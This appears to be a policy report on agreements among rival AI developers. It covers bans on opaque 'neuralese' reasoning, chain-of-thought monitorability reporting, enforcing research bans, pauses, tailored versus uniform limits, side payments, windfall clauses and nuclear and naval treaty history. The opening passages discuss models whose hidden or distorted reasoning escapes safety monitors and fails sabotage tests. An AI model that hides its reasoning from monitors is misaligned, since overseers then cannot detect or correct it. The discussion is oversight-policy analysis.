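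Another participant would rather ban the architecture. By the time a model fails the sabotage test, its developer has paid for the training run and badly wants to ship. Staff will then argue over whether the test was fair, and the company may settle for a little extra training to patch the problem. The tests also cover only the misbehaviour that people thought to test for. The first participant replies that it is easier to get a technique dropped once there is clear evidence against it. But the evidence may come too late. A new architecture might initially make little difference and then make hidden reasoning improve faster with each generation, so that developers depend on it before the trend is visible.

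The second argument seems stronger for an agreement between rivals. The developer furthest ahead with neuralese has the most to lose from a failed test and also controls most of the evidence. A ban on the architecture settles the matter before anyone has spent money on developing it. But a ban also gives up the chance that somebody will learn to monitor neuralese well, and the developer closest to doing that would lose the most.

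The ban on architecture is also easier to check than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers report "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest chain of computing steps a model can take without writing anything readable. Outside evaluators could verify the figure without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Redwood would have the reports cover internal prototypes too, because a developer can drop an architecture more easily at that stage.

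Training that distorts the written reasoning leaves no such trace in the architecture, so inspectors would have to examine how the developer rewarded the model. The existing norm is also loose. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, recommends that developers "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'", all else equal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says a developer might reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning if supervising that reasoning made the model much better aligned. That exception would be hard to police, because any developer accused of breaking the rule could invoke it.

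As a first step, Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five things: outsiders' access to the reasoning and details of the architecture, how legible the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects what the model computed, how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor, and how much the reasoning helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have between them reported all five, but no single company has. Shared reporting could give each developer some assurance that its rivals were bearing the tax too. That assurance would be enough in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Astra is a discouraging case, because OpenAI disclosed the decline, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway.

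### How could inspectors verify a research ban?

Scher lists 28 ways to build confidence that nobody is doing banned AI research. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations known to be capable of the work, five at the use of declared chips, and three at stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

For detecting secret projects, Scher rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering highest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests interviews, sting operations and international search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no member has used that right.

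In known organisations, inspectors could work on site full time, as they have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher expects more from automated tools. An AI reviewer could read all of a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it breaks the rules, which would ease the fear that inspections leak secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the reviewer saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Companies could also have to register research plans in advance, though it is hard to predict where research will lead. Employees could sign statements that no forbidden work is under way, which would take little effort, but a determined cheat could get round them.

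A ban on research is hard to enforce mainly because research needs so little equipment. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But some of the most valuable ideas show benefits only in large experiments, which are easier to detect.

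As long as research depends on people, researchers are easier to monitor than chips. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter at perhaps tens of thousands, and guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. But if AI can do the research, a secret project needs very few people. Suppose each member of a secret team has an independent 3 per cent chance per year of reporting it. A team of 20 then has a 46 per cent chance of exposure each year, and a team of five has a 14 per cent chance. Deterring developer X, whose private gain is 11, takes a 37 per cent chance of exposure, so X would be deterred if the project needed 20 people but not if it needed only five. A research ban is therefore easier to enforce if it begins before AI can do most of the work.

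### Pauses, floors, lags and ceilings

Some proposals would slow research without banning it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares several, using a model of one lab with the same illustrative 18-month takeoff and 75 per cent chance of catastrophe as in Gan's other papers. A regulator would like to guarantee that the danger in any month stays below a ceiling and that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late, since a longer delay might let a rival catch up. But the regulator must choose a rule without knowing how much protection a month of safety research provides.

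| Rule | What an inspector must observe | What it fixes | Chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12-month pause at the start | That no compute goes into more capable models | Dates | 4.7 points lower |
| Compute floors, leaving 7.7% for capability research | How the lab classifies its compute, and what safety research it publishes | Dates | 5.4 points higher |
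| Researchers use models 21 months old | Which model they use | Dates | 16.8 points higher |
| Risk ceiling | The danger itself, as outside assessors judge it | Monthly danger | Development can't finish |

The first three rules can guarantee the deadline but not the level of danger. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can even do harm, because the lab spends longer with dangerous models. The lag is worst because it slows the lab most near the end. An early pause helps because the lab waits while its models are weak, then uses the accumulated compute to get through the later stages faster. The risk ceiling limits the danger, but it can't guarantee the deadline because the delay depends on how productive safety research is. The delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 25 if it is half as productive and 52 if a quarter as productive.

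A regulator can sometimes promise both to keep danger within Gan's ceiling and to meet the deadline, which allows 30 months. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Halving the danger takes about three months even if the lab devotes all its compute to safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises. If it is at least 69 per cent as productive, the lab can meet both by spending a year only on safety, then developing at the usual pace and putting all its spare compute into safety. The chance of catastrophe is then at most 8 per cent, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. A company that depends on sales would find that harder to survive than a state programme would.

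The lag is a milder ban on automated research and would also most disadvantage the developer whose models are improving fastest. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a nine-month lag, which in August 2026 would have limited Anthropic's researchers to the models of November 2025, when Claude presumably led less than 1 per cent of their work. Inspectors could check compliance from usage logs. Compute floors would cause more disputes, because the same experiment may serve both safety and capability. Anthropic counted about 6 per cent of its research compute as safety work in a sample week in July, according to Mint, while the AI Futures Project's example requires 25 per cent of all compute. Relabelling existing research as safety work would be the easiest way to close some of that gap.

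### Compute limits and capability bans compared

A compute cap is most restrictive for the developer with the most chips, a ban on automated research for the one whose models do the most research, and a ban on neuralese for the one that has made it work. These may be three different companies. Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, might become more competitive under a low compute cap and less competitive under a ban on automated research. A company's support for one kind of rule is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept another.

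A compute limit is still easier to check than a ban on a method or a capability. Inspectors need access to code and staff to enforce a ban on a method, and they need a trained model and a test that everybody trusts to enforce a ban on a measured capability. A capability ban is harder to evade with better algorithms than a compute limit is, because it applies however little compute the developer used.

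Scher argues that neither chip controls nor research restrictions would be enough alone. The draft treaty that would cap training runs leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Many past innovations needed only eight, so a secret team could keep improving its algorithms. But if inspectors also read the code for every large training run, the team could not use a new method in one of those runs without revealing it. To keep the method secret, the team would also need a large hidden data centre, which is much harder to conceal than eight chips.

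## Would tailored limits or payments do better than one rule for all?

A ban is all or nothing, but many rules set a degree of restraint, which can differ between developers. Suppose developers X, Y and Z can each cut their planned use of a restricted technique by a share q, from 0 (no restraint) to 1 (giving it up). A full cut by any one of them spares every developer 2 units of harm, and a partial cut spares them proportionally less. A developer that cuts by q loses k × q²/2 units, where k is 12 for X, 8 for Y and 6 for Z. This loss rises slowly at first and faster as the cut deepens, at a rate of kq per unit of further cut.

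Without an agreement, each developer weighs that cost against the 2 it saves itself, and stops where kq = 2.

| | X | Y | Z | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement (cuts of 0.17, 0.25 and 0.33) | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 3.75 |
| Uniform cut of 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| Uniform cut of 0.69 | 1.28 | 2.24 | 2.72 | 6.23 |
| Tailored cuts of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 6.75 |

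Under a uniform rule, Y and Z must each match every unit X cuts, so X saves 6 per unit instead of 2. X therefore favours tightening the rule until 12q = 6, at a cut of 0.5. By the same reasoning, Y would like a cut of 0.75 and Z a cut of 1.

The uniform cut with the highest total is 0.69, but X would refuse it because X gets more with no agreement. X would accept any cut up to 0.67, and a cut of 0.67 gives a total of 6.22. So if Y and Z could make X a final offer, X's reluctance would barely lower the total, but if X can insist on the cut it likes best, the total is only 5.75.

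Tailored limits raise the total payoff further. Each unit of cutting saves the three developers 6 in total, so the best plan has each of them cut until the next unit would cost it 6. Under this plan, Z gives up the technique entirely because restraint costs it least. All three do better than with no agreement, but Z gets 1.50 instead of the 2.25 it would get from a uniform cut of 0.5. X could pay Z 1 to accept the tailored cuts. The payoffs would then be 2, 2.25 and 2.5, and all three would prefer this deal to the uniform cut.

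The plan depends on each developer's k, which only that developer knows. If Z claimed that its k was 8, the plan would assign it a cut of 0.75, and its payoff would rise from 1.50 to 2.31. Each developer gains most by claiming three times its true cost. If all of them do so, the plan assigns them cuts of 0.17, 0.25 and 0.33, the same cuts they would have made with no agreement. A uniform rule set at the lowest cut that anyone proposes gives them no reason to lie. X gets the cut it wants, and Y and Z could change the result only by proposing a smaller cut than X's, which would hurt them.

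Either agreement also gives one developer a reason to stay out. If X refused to join a uniform rule, Y and Z would still gain by agreeing on a cut of 0.5 between themselves, and X would get 2.17 instead of 1.50. Under tailored limits, Z would get 2.00 by staying out instead of 1.50 by joining. The developers could agree that nothing takes effect until all three sign, but X might doubt that Y and Z would give up a pact that benefits them both.

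### One number or many

In *Internalizing the Climate Externality*, the economist Martin Weitzman makes a general case for negotiating a single number. He proposes that countries negotiate one minimum carbon price, with each government keeping the revenue it collects. The Kyoto Protocol instead sought a separate binding cap on each country's carbon emissions, and he thinks it has decayed into a patchwork of voluntary regional measures.

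Weitzman thinks a good subject for negotiation should keep the total cost of restraint low and offer a focal point, Schelling's term for a solution so obvious that people converge on it. It should also contain a "countervailing force" against self-interest. A higher uniform price costs a country more, but it also makes every other country emit less, which is why X counts 6 instead of 2 under a uniform rule. Weitzman can't prove that one price is easier to negotiate than many quantities, but he calls it a plausible conjecture.

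His single number is a price, though, so the cuts can differ. Suppose X, Y and Z were countries that each made their labs pay 6 for every unit of use. The labs would cut until the next unit cost them 6, which gives the tailored cuts of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 without anyone reporting its costs. X and Y would both propose a price of 6, and Z, whose labs would cut the most, would propose 4.5. Even if the lowest proposal won, the total gain would be 6.33, more than any uniform cut can achieve. A majority vote would choose 6 and reach the full 6.75. *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (Weitzman 2014) shows more generally that majority rule sets a price close to the efficient one when the median benefit per person from restraint is close to the average.

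For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a fee on each operation of training compute. But a fee doesn't cap how much compute a developer uses, so one that expects a large enough gain will pay it and carry on. That is tolerable when the total harm is the sum of what each developer does, but not when the danger depends on whoever is furthest ahead.

### An experiment with unequal negotiators

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in Munich that tested whether people with unequal costs and benefits cooperate more when they negotiate a single common commitment. The 500 participants, who were told nothing about climate, played in groups of four. In most groups, each player had a different combination of costs and benefits.

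| Type | Money at the start | Return on each unit that anyone invests | Most it can invest | Gain if all four invest 75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 | 0.4 | 100 | 45 |
| B | 120 | 0.4 | 100 | 45 |
| C | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 165 |
| D | 80 | 0.6 | 80 | 105 |

A unit invested in the common project returns 2.2 to the group in total but always less than 1 to the investor, so a selfish player acting alone invests nothing. The group does best with a total investment of 300.

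Each round began with the players deciding whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined had three minutes to post proposals, and then committed themselves in one of three ways, depending on the session:

- individual commitments, where each player bound only itself;
- a complex common commitment, which listed an amount for every participant and took effect only if all of them accepted the same list;
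- a uniform common commitment, where each player proposed a minimum for everyone and the lowest proposal became binding.

Everyone then chose how much to invest. In the sessions with enforcement, players who had made a commitment had to invest at least that amount, while those who had stayed out could invest any amount. In other sessions, anyone could break a commitment without penalty. Each person played five rounds, with new partners drawn at random for each round. The results below are percentages of the best possible total and include the players who stayed out.

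| | Individual | Complex | Uniform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committed, with enforcement | 40 | 33 | 73 |
| Invested, with enforcement | 45 | 48 | 83 |
| Committed, without enforcement | 65 | 25 | 78 |
| Invested, without enforcement | 34 | 34 | 52 |
| Invested, with enforcement and four identical players | 41 | 58 | 57 |

Among unequal players, uniform commitments produced by far the most investment, even though more players free rode by staying out of the negotiations. With enforcement, 82 per cent of players joined negotiations over uniform commitments, compared with 83 per cent for individual and 88 per cent for complex ones. Unenforced uniform commitments produced slightly more investment than enforced commitments of the other two kinds. Enforcement raised investment by 31 percentage points under uniform commitments, but by only 11 under individual and 14 under complex ones.

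Only 43 per cent of complex negotiations ended in a deal, although those deals committed players to 87 per cent of the efficient amount. Most players said afterwards that they had not needed more time. When all four players were identical, an equal split was the obvious deal, and the complex format did as well as the uniform one. The uniform rule therefore did better only among unequal players, even though one might expect them to want different terms.

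Part of that advantage came from how the formats handled disagreement. A single veto could block a complex deal, but under the uniform format the lowest proposal took effect automatically, so there was always a deal. The experiment doesn't show how tailored commitments would have done with a similar default.

The payoffs also suited a uniform rule unusually well. When all four players took part, A and B did best if everyone invested 85, and C and D if everyone invested 75. The lowest proposal was therefore efficient and close to everyone's favourite. X, Y and Z disagree much more, and their lowest proposal adds only two thirds as much to the no-agreement total as the tailored cuts would. The experiment also included no player like a developer that loses from any worthwhile rule.

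Under a uniform rule, one very reluctant party can hold everyone to a small cut. Suppose a fourth developer, W, has a k of 40. It would propose a cut of 0.2, which would leave X, Y and Z with 1.36, 1.44 and 1.48. If they left W out and agreed on 0.5, they would get 1.60, 2.10 and 2.35. Schmidt and Ockenfels raise the same concern about a climate treaty among 192 countries, and suggest that a club of the main emitters should start without the rest. AI developers could also start without W if each developer's harm adds to the total, but not if W could take the lead and do all the damage by itself.

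Individual commitments may also work better outside the laboratory. In the laboratory, players could pledge nothing without anyone's permission. Harstad (2022), in *A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, models negotiations like those before the Paris Agreement, in which each country proposes only its own contribution but all must approve the whole set. When countries are unsure how much delay the others will tolerate, each takes some account of the others' interests in its pledge. Pledges can also be conditional. If Y and Z each promised to match every unit that X cut, X would again count 6 instead of 2. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* finds in a model that such promises increase both restraint and welfare, even among countries that act strategically.

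### The price of haggling

The players in Munich could see what each proposal would pay everyone. Real developers hide this information, and *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation* (Harstad, 2007) gives such secrecy as the main reason to prefer a uniform rule. In its model, two regions negotiate over pollution that drifts between them, and neither knows how much the other values clean air. An earlier version, in the thesis *Organizing Cooperation* (Harstad, 2003), explains how this delays agreement. A region that accepts quickly reveals that it badly wants a deal, so the other can leave it most of the work. Each region therefore stalls to look reluctant. If both must contribute the same amount, stalling gains them nothing and they agree at once.

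The choice between uniform and tailored limits then depends on whether a better fit is worth a longer negotiation. Suppose the payoffs of X, Y and Z are yearly and the technique will matter for only three years. Compared with no agreement, tailored cuts add 3 a year to the developers' total payoff, and a uniform cut of 0.5 adds 2. If tailoring takes a year longer to negotiate, it loses its whole advantage, because two years of tailored cuts and three years of the uniform cut both add 6. Delay could hurt AI developers more than this, because in Gan's model of a pause the chance of a workable agreement disappears as compute grows.

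Payments between the regions have mixed effects. They let a region be compensated for doing more, and let it show what it values by proposing a trade instead of stalling. But they also give regions more reason to seem reluctant, since a reluctant region may now be paid as well as do less. Harstad finds that if payments are allowed, the regions should always be free to differ in what they do. Under some conditions, however, forbidding both payments and differences works better than allowing both.

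The regions have to commit to that restriction before they know what clean air will be worth to them, because once they know, one of them will want to reopen the terms. AI developers already know roughly where they stand on compute, so X would hold out for tailored cuts and Z for a uniform one. They know much less about which of them will profit from research methods that nobody has made work yet, so they could more easily agree on the form of a rule for those methods.

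### When unequal duties hold better than equal ones

A tailored rule can be easier to enforce than a uniform one if it requires the most from the right party. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) study a game in which players receive an income each round and choose what fraction to put into a common pot. The organisers multiply each player's contribution by that player's productivity and divide the total equally among the players.

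With two players, full contributions are an equilibrium if the chance of another round, which works like a discount factor, is high enough. Player 1, with income e₁ and productivity r₁, obeys if that chance is at least

(2 − r₁)e₁ / (r₂e₂),

and the same formula with the labels swapped applies to player 2. The numerator reflects what the player saves by holding back its income, and the denominator reflects what it loses when the other player retaliates. The table applies the formula to the five versions of the game that Hauser and colleagues ran online, with about 40 pairs of people in each.

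| Version | Incomes | Productivities | Lowest chance of another round that sustains cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal incomes | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 |
| More productive player is richer | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 |
| More productive player is poorer | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | none (1.11) |

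Inequality in income alone makes cooperation harder, but if one player is more productive, giving that player more income makes cooperation easier. For productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the best arrangement gives the more productive player about 69 per cent of the income. Too much inequality prevents cooperation in every version of the model. People behaved much as the theory predicts. Pairs produced the largest surplus when the more productive player was richer, and cooperation soon broke down when that player was poorer.

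For AI developers, income corresponds to how much restraint a developer can offer, and productivity to how much harm each unit of its restraint prevents. An agreement should be sturdiest when the developer with the most restraint to offer also prevents the most harm per unit. But the developer with the most compute may not be the most efficient. If a smaller rival gets more out of each operation, then an operation forgone by the larger developer prevents less harm than one forgone by the rival, and the pair may resemble the combination that failed.

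The players' sense of fairness also matters. When the richer player was also more productive, most rich players gave the same share of their money as their partner, although this meant giving three times as much. When the richer player was less productive, no clear norm emerged, and rich players often gave only the same amount as their partner. "The same for everyone" can therefore mean that each developer halves its training compute or that all stay under one cap. A cap can reverse the developers' ranking, which a percentage cut would preserve.

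*Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Flores, Vainstein and colleagues, 2023) gives some support to equal contributions. It simulates players on grids who copy successful neighbours. On some grids, mixed contributions led to less cooperation than the best uniform contribution. But these players don't plan or bargain, so this is weak evidence about companies or states.

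### Paying a developer to hold back

A payment can bring in a developer that would otherwise refuse. For example, X gains 15 from the technique and would lose 3 overall under a total ban, while Y and Z would together gain 12, so they could cover X's loss. But Y and Z can't observe how much X gains from the technique. If X really gained 11, it would join without payment, but it could collect 3 by claiming to gain 15.

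Suppose Y and Z think X would gain 15 by staying out of the ban with probability p, and 11 otherwise. If they offer X 3, it joins in either case and they keep 9. If they offer nothing, X joins only if its gain from staying out is 11, so they expect 12(1 − p). When p is below a quarter, they do better by offering nothing, but the ban sometimes fails when a payment would have saved it. When p is above a quarter, they do better by paying, but the payment may go to a developer that would have joined anyway.

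Instalments work better than a lump sum because they give a developer more to lose by cheating. Suppose X gains 11 in a year when it cheats, and Y and Z pay it a total of 1 at the end of each year in which nobody has caught it cheating. The payments lower the discount factor X needs to obey from 0.875 to 0.75. If the discount factor is 0.95 and detection is uncertain, they also lower the yearly chance of detection needed to deter X from 37 per cent to 18 per cent. Countries have used money to win acceptance of a common limit before, as under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

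Developers could also pay in kind. Access to chips or to a rival's best model works well as an ongoing payment because the supplier can cut it off if the receiver breaks the agreement. But a follower can train its own model on the outputs and keep that model after the access ends. Safety research is hard to take back once shared, so threatening to withdraw it has little force, though a developer loses less by sharing it than by paying money, because the research also protects that developer from the receiver's accidents. Sharing it is riskier without a limit on capabilities, since labs that feel safer may speed up, and a method for controlling a model may also make the model more useful.

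All these payments reward developers for looking dangerous. Once others start paying for restraint, a company that never intended to use a technique has a reason to prepare to use it. Percentage cuts similarly reward developers for exaggerating their plans. If Z announces plans twice as large as its real ones, a cut of a half leaves its real plans unchanged. And under US antitrust law, paying a competitor to produce less would look even more like a cartel than a joint pause does.

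Payments can also affect who negotiates. In *Do Side Payments Help?* (Harstad 2008), each party appoints a negotiator who cares less about the project than the party does, because a reluctant negotiator gets a better price. But reluctant negotiators approve too few projects. Payments may still be necessary when one party would otherwise refuse, but they can do more harm than good when the parties differ little.

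### Sharing the winnings

Developers could instead share what the winner of a race earns. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a developer's promise to donate a substantial part of its profits from AI to good causes if those profits ever become extremely large. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team can overtake a more capable rival by taking fewer precautions.

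In the earlier example, the lead is 0.3 and the runner-up considers losing half as bad as a disaster. Without a donation clause, the leader's payoff is 0.6, the runner-up's is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. Suppose instead that both sign a clause to donate 53 per cent of the prize, and both value a donated dollar at 60 per cent of one they keep. Winning is then worth less compared with losing, because the donations benefit the loser as much as the winner. The runner-up has less reason to cut corners, so the leader can choose complete safety. The leader's payoff rises to 0.79 and the runner-up's to 0.55, even though the winner gives away more than half the prize.

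A direct rule requiring complete safety would leave the runner-up tempted to cheat. The windfall clause removes that temptation, so nobody needs to inspect the developers' precautions.

With these numbers, the leader would sign if it valued a donated dollar at 38 cents or more. A leader far enough ahead to choose complete safety without an agreement would refuse, since it would give up part of its prize and get nothing in return. Developers are more willing to sign when a race is more dangerous. For example, if five bitter rivals didn't yet know their own strength and faced an 83 per cent chance of disaster, each would pledge the entire prize even if it valued a donated dollar at only 4 cents.

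Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so no developer can gain by letting the others sign without it. They also find that a developer that signed early would usually still prefer the clause to no clause after learning its position in the race, and conclude that early promises are credible. But that comparison applies only during the race. A developer that has safely won would have to pay a fortune without becoming any safer. The clause therefore reduces the need for monitoring during the race but relies on outsiders to collect the payment afterward, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might by then be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

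### One tax for developers that disagree about the danger

If X, Y and Z are companies under one government, a tax could bring about the tailored cuts without bargaining. Each company already counts the 2 of harm it does itself with each unit of use, so the government charges it 4 per unit for the harm to the other two. Each company then cuts its use until cutting another unit would cost it 6, and the government doesn't need to know anyone's k.

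The government does need to know what the companies believe. If Z thinks the technique is harmless, it responds only to the tax and cuts 0.67 instead of 1. To get the full cut, the government would have to charge Z 6 and the others 4. But if doubters paid a higher rate, Z would claim to be as worried as everyone else. Guerreiro and colleagues find this incentive to pretend to be worried in their model of a regulator and a single developer. In a negotiation over side payments, by contrast, a developer gains by playing down the danger.

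Making companies pay for actual damage afterwards would not change the behavior of a developer that doubts the risk either. Liability also works badly for catastrophes, even if everyone agrees about the risk, because a company can't pay more than it has. Guerreiro and colleagues show that when a developer's payments can't exceed its revenue, liability no longer leads it to the right decisions.

With a single tax rate, the regulator in their model can still get the final decision on release right. It taxes away all the revenue from an AI system that is too dangerous and charges nothing for one that is safe enough, which amounts to a ban or a permit. But a single rate can't also get the size of the earlier trial right. More optimistic developers want to include more users, so a rate that suits the average developer doesn't suit the rest. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem. This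 reasoning assumes the regulator knows what the system is worth to its users. A government that didn't know how much X, Y and Z would lose by holding back could not work out their tailored limits, and would face the exaggerated claims that a tax avoids.

Disagreement about the danger also undermines the uniform rule that did so well in Munich. If Z thinks a unit of restraint spares it only 0.5 of harm instead of 2, it will propose a common cut of 0.25, and under the lowest-proposal rule X and Y can hold each other to no more than that. Because the rule protects every developer from promising more than it wants, the developer that believes least in the danger has the most control over the common cut.

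## What happened when rivals with unequal stakes accepted common limits?

Three treaties have dealt with inequality among their members in different ways. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear test explosions for every member. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits on its members' navies. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, set a common goal but gave poorer countries more time and money to meet it. It also cut off trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't join.

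### The nuclear test ban

In the University of Oslo's text of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, members promise "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The rule is uniform, but some countries had already learned far more from testing than others. The table's counts come from the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*.

| Country | Tests before the treaty opened for signature | Tests since |
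| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1,032 | 0 |
| Soviet Union (later Russia) | 715 | 0 |
| France | 210 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 0 |
| China | 45 | 0 |
| India | 1 | 2 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 2 |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 |

A country learns less from each successive nuclear test, so a test ban least holds back the countries that have tested most. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* describes a 2002 talk in Beijing in which a scientist from China's testing programme told his colleagues that the two superpowers had wanted the ban to lock in their advantage over China. India, with a single test in 1974, had even more to learn from testing.

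India was the first country to call for a halt to nuclear testing, in 1954, but on 20 June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that India would not sign the draft test ban treaty. The *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1996) gives her reasons. The draft banned explosions but left the nuclear powers free to improve their weapons in laboratories and didn't commit them to giving those weapons up, while India's neighbours were continuing their own weapons programmes. She also complained that some powers had gone on testing during the negotiations to collect data for computer simulations. France carried out its last test that January and China in July, and both then signed. An AI developer could likewise rush through large training runs just before a compute cap took effect.

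India was in the position of a party whose rival would have held back even without a ban. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped nuclear testing by 1992, so their promises gave India little new. The test ban treaty would have made their restraint harder to reverse, and it might also have bound Pakistan, whose ambassador said in August 1996 that his country would endorse the draft despite its flaws. India valued its freedom to test more than either benefit.

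RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American negotiator called India insincere and said it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option. A later journal article, *India and the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, also attributes the refusal to national security. A security motive doesn't show that India's complaint about fairness was false, since a country with more to gain from testing would lose more from the ban. Pakistan's ambassador had warned that any escalation would meet "a matching response" (United Nations, *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan tested two weeks later. Both then declared moratoriums, which they have kept.

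India's veto stopped the Geneva conference from forwarding the draft, so supporters took it straight to the UN General Assembly, which approved it in September 1996. But the treaty enters into force only when 44 named countries, including India, have all ratified it, as NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. This clause protects each country from being bound while a dangerous rival is not, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto over the treaty's entry into force for everyone.

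### The American refusal

The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). The United States should have found the ban easy to accept, because it had already carried out half of all nuclear tests.

The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) describes two main doubts about the treaty. One was whether anyone could detect very small tests. President Clinton conceded that this was difficult, but his officials argued that tests too small to detect would have no military significance. The other was whether American weapons would remain reliable without testing. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, said confidence in them would inevitably decline. The directors of the three weapons laboratories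 said that replacing tests with a $4.5 billion-a-year research programme meant entering "uncharted waters", though they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded the programme.

The game-theoretic models treat a country as one player with one private gain, but senators disagreed about whether the treaty was worth having. Forty-four Democrats and four Republicans voted for it, while 50 Republicans and one independent voted against it. Ratification requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can block a treaty that the president and most of the Senate want. Whether the country joins therefore depends on its more reluctant politicians, whatever the country as a whole would gain.

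The United States continued the moratorium it had begun in 1992, so it obeyed a ban it had refused to join. X, by contrast, would join a ban and then break it.

### A ban that never took effect

By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, but nine of the 44 that must ratify it before it takes effect had not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*.

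The monitoring system works anyway, with more than 90 per cent of its planned 337 stations and laboratories running. They detect shock waves and sample the air for radioactive particles. Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban treaty's organisation, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that Russia has kept its 32 sites running since it revoked its ratification. He says the network can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere in the world (WTOP News, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026).

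But the treaty allows inspections of suspected test sites only once it is in force. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling the shock to hide it, a charge China called groundless (Deep Cuts Commission, *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests*, 2026). An inspection might have settled the matter, but neither country has ratified the treaty. The senators who doubted that the ban could be verified helped keep its strongest means of verification out of use.

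In late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume nuclear testing. Russia's deputy foreign minister said Russia would test only if the United States did so first. That position is consistent with a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

The five countries that had tested most also kept to the general moratorium after India, Pakistan and North Korea broke it. Under a grim trigger, India's tests would have sent everyone back to testing, but only Pakistan, the rival most directly threatened, responded with its own tests. The moratorium was less fragile because the five had little left to learn from tests and so abstained, as Z would if its private gain were only 2.

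### Unequal limits for unequal navies

The Washington treaty allowed Britain and the United States about 500,000 tons each of capital ships, the largest warships, Japan about 300,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, according to RGS History's *Washington Conference 1921 information sheet* (2015). Article II of the official British text, FCDO (1924), also required Britain, the United States and Japan to dispose of all capital ships other than those they were allowed to keep, including ships still under construction.

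The United States had the most to gain from an unlimited naval race because it could outbuild everyone. Japan began the talks with 55 per cent as many capital ships as the United States but an economy only 18 per cent as large, according to an online history, *Washington Naval Treaty*. The treaty's ratio of three to five allowed Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage. If each country had built in proportion to its economy, Japan would have had only 18 per cent.

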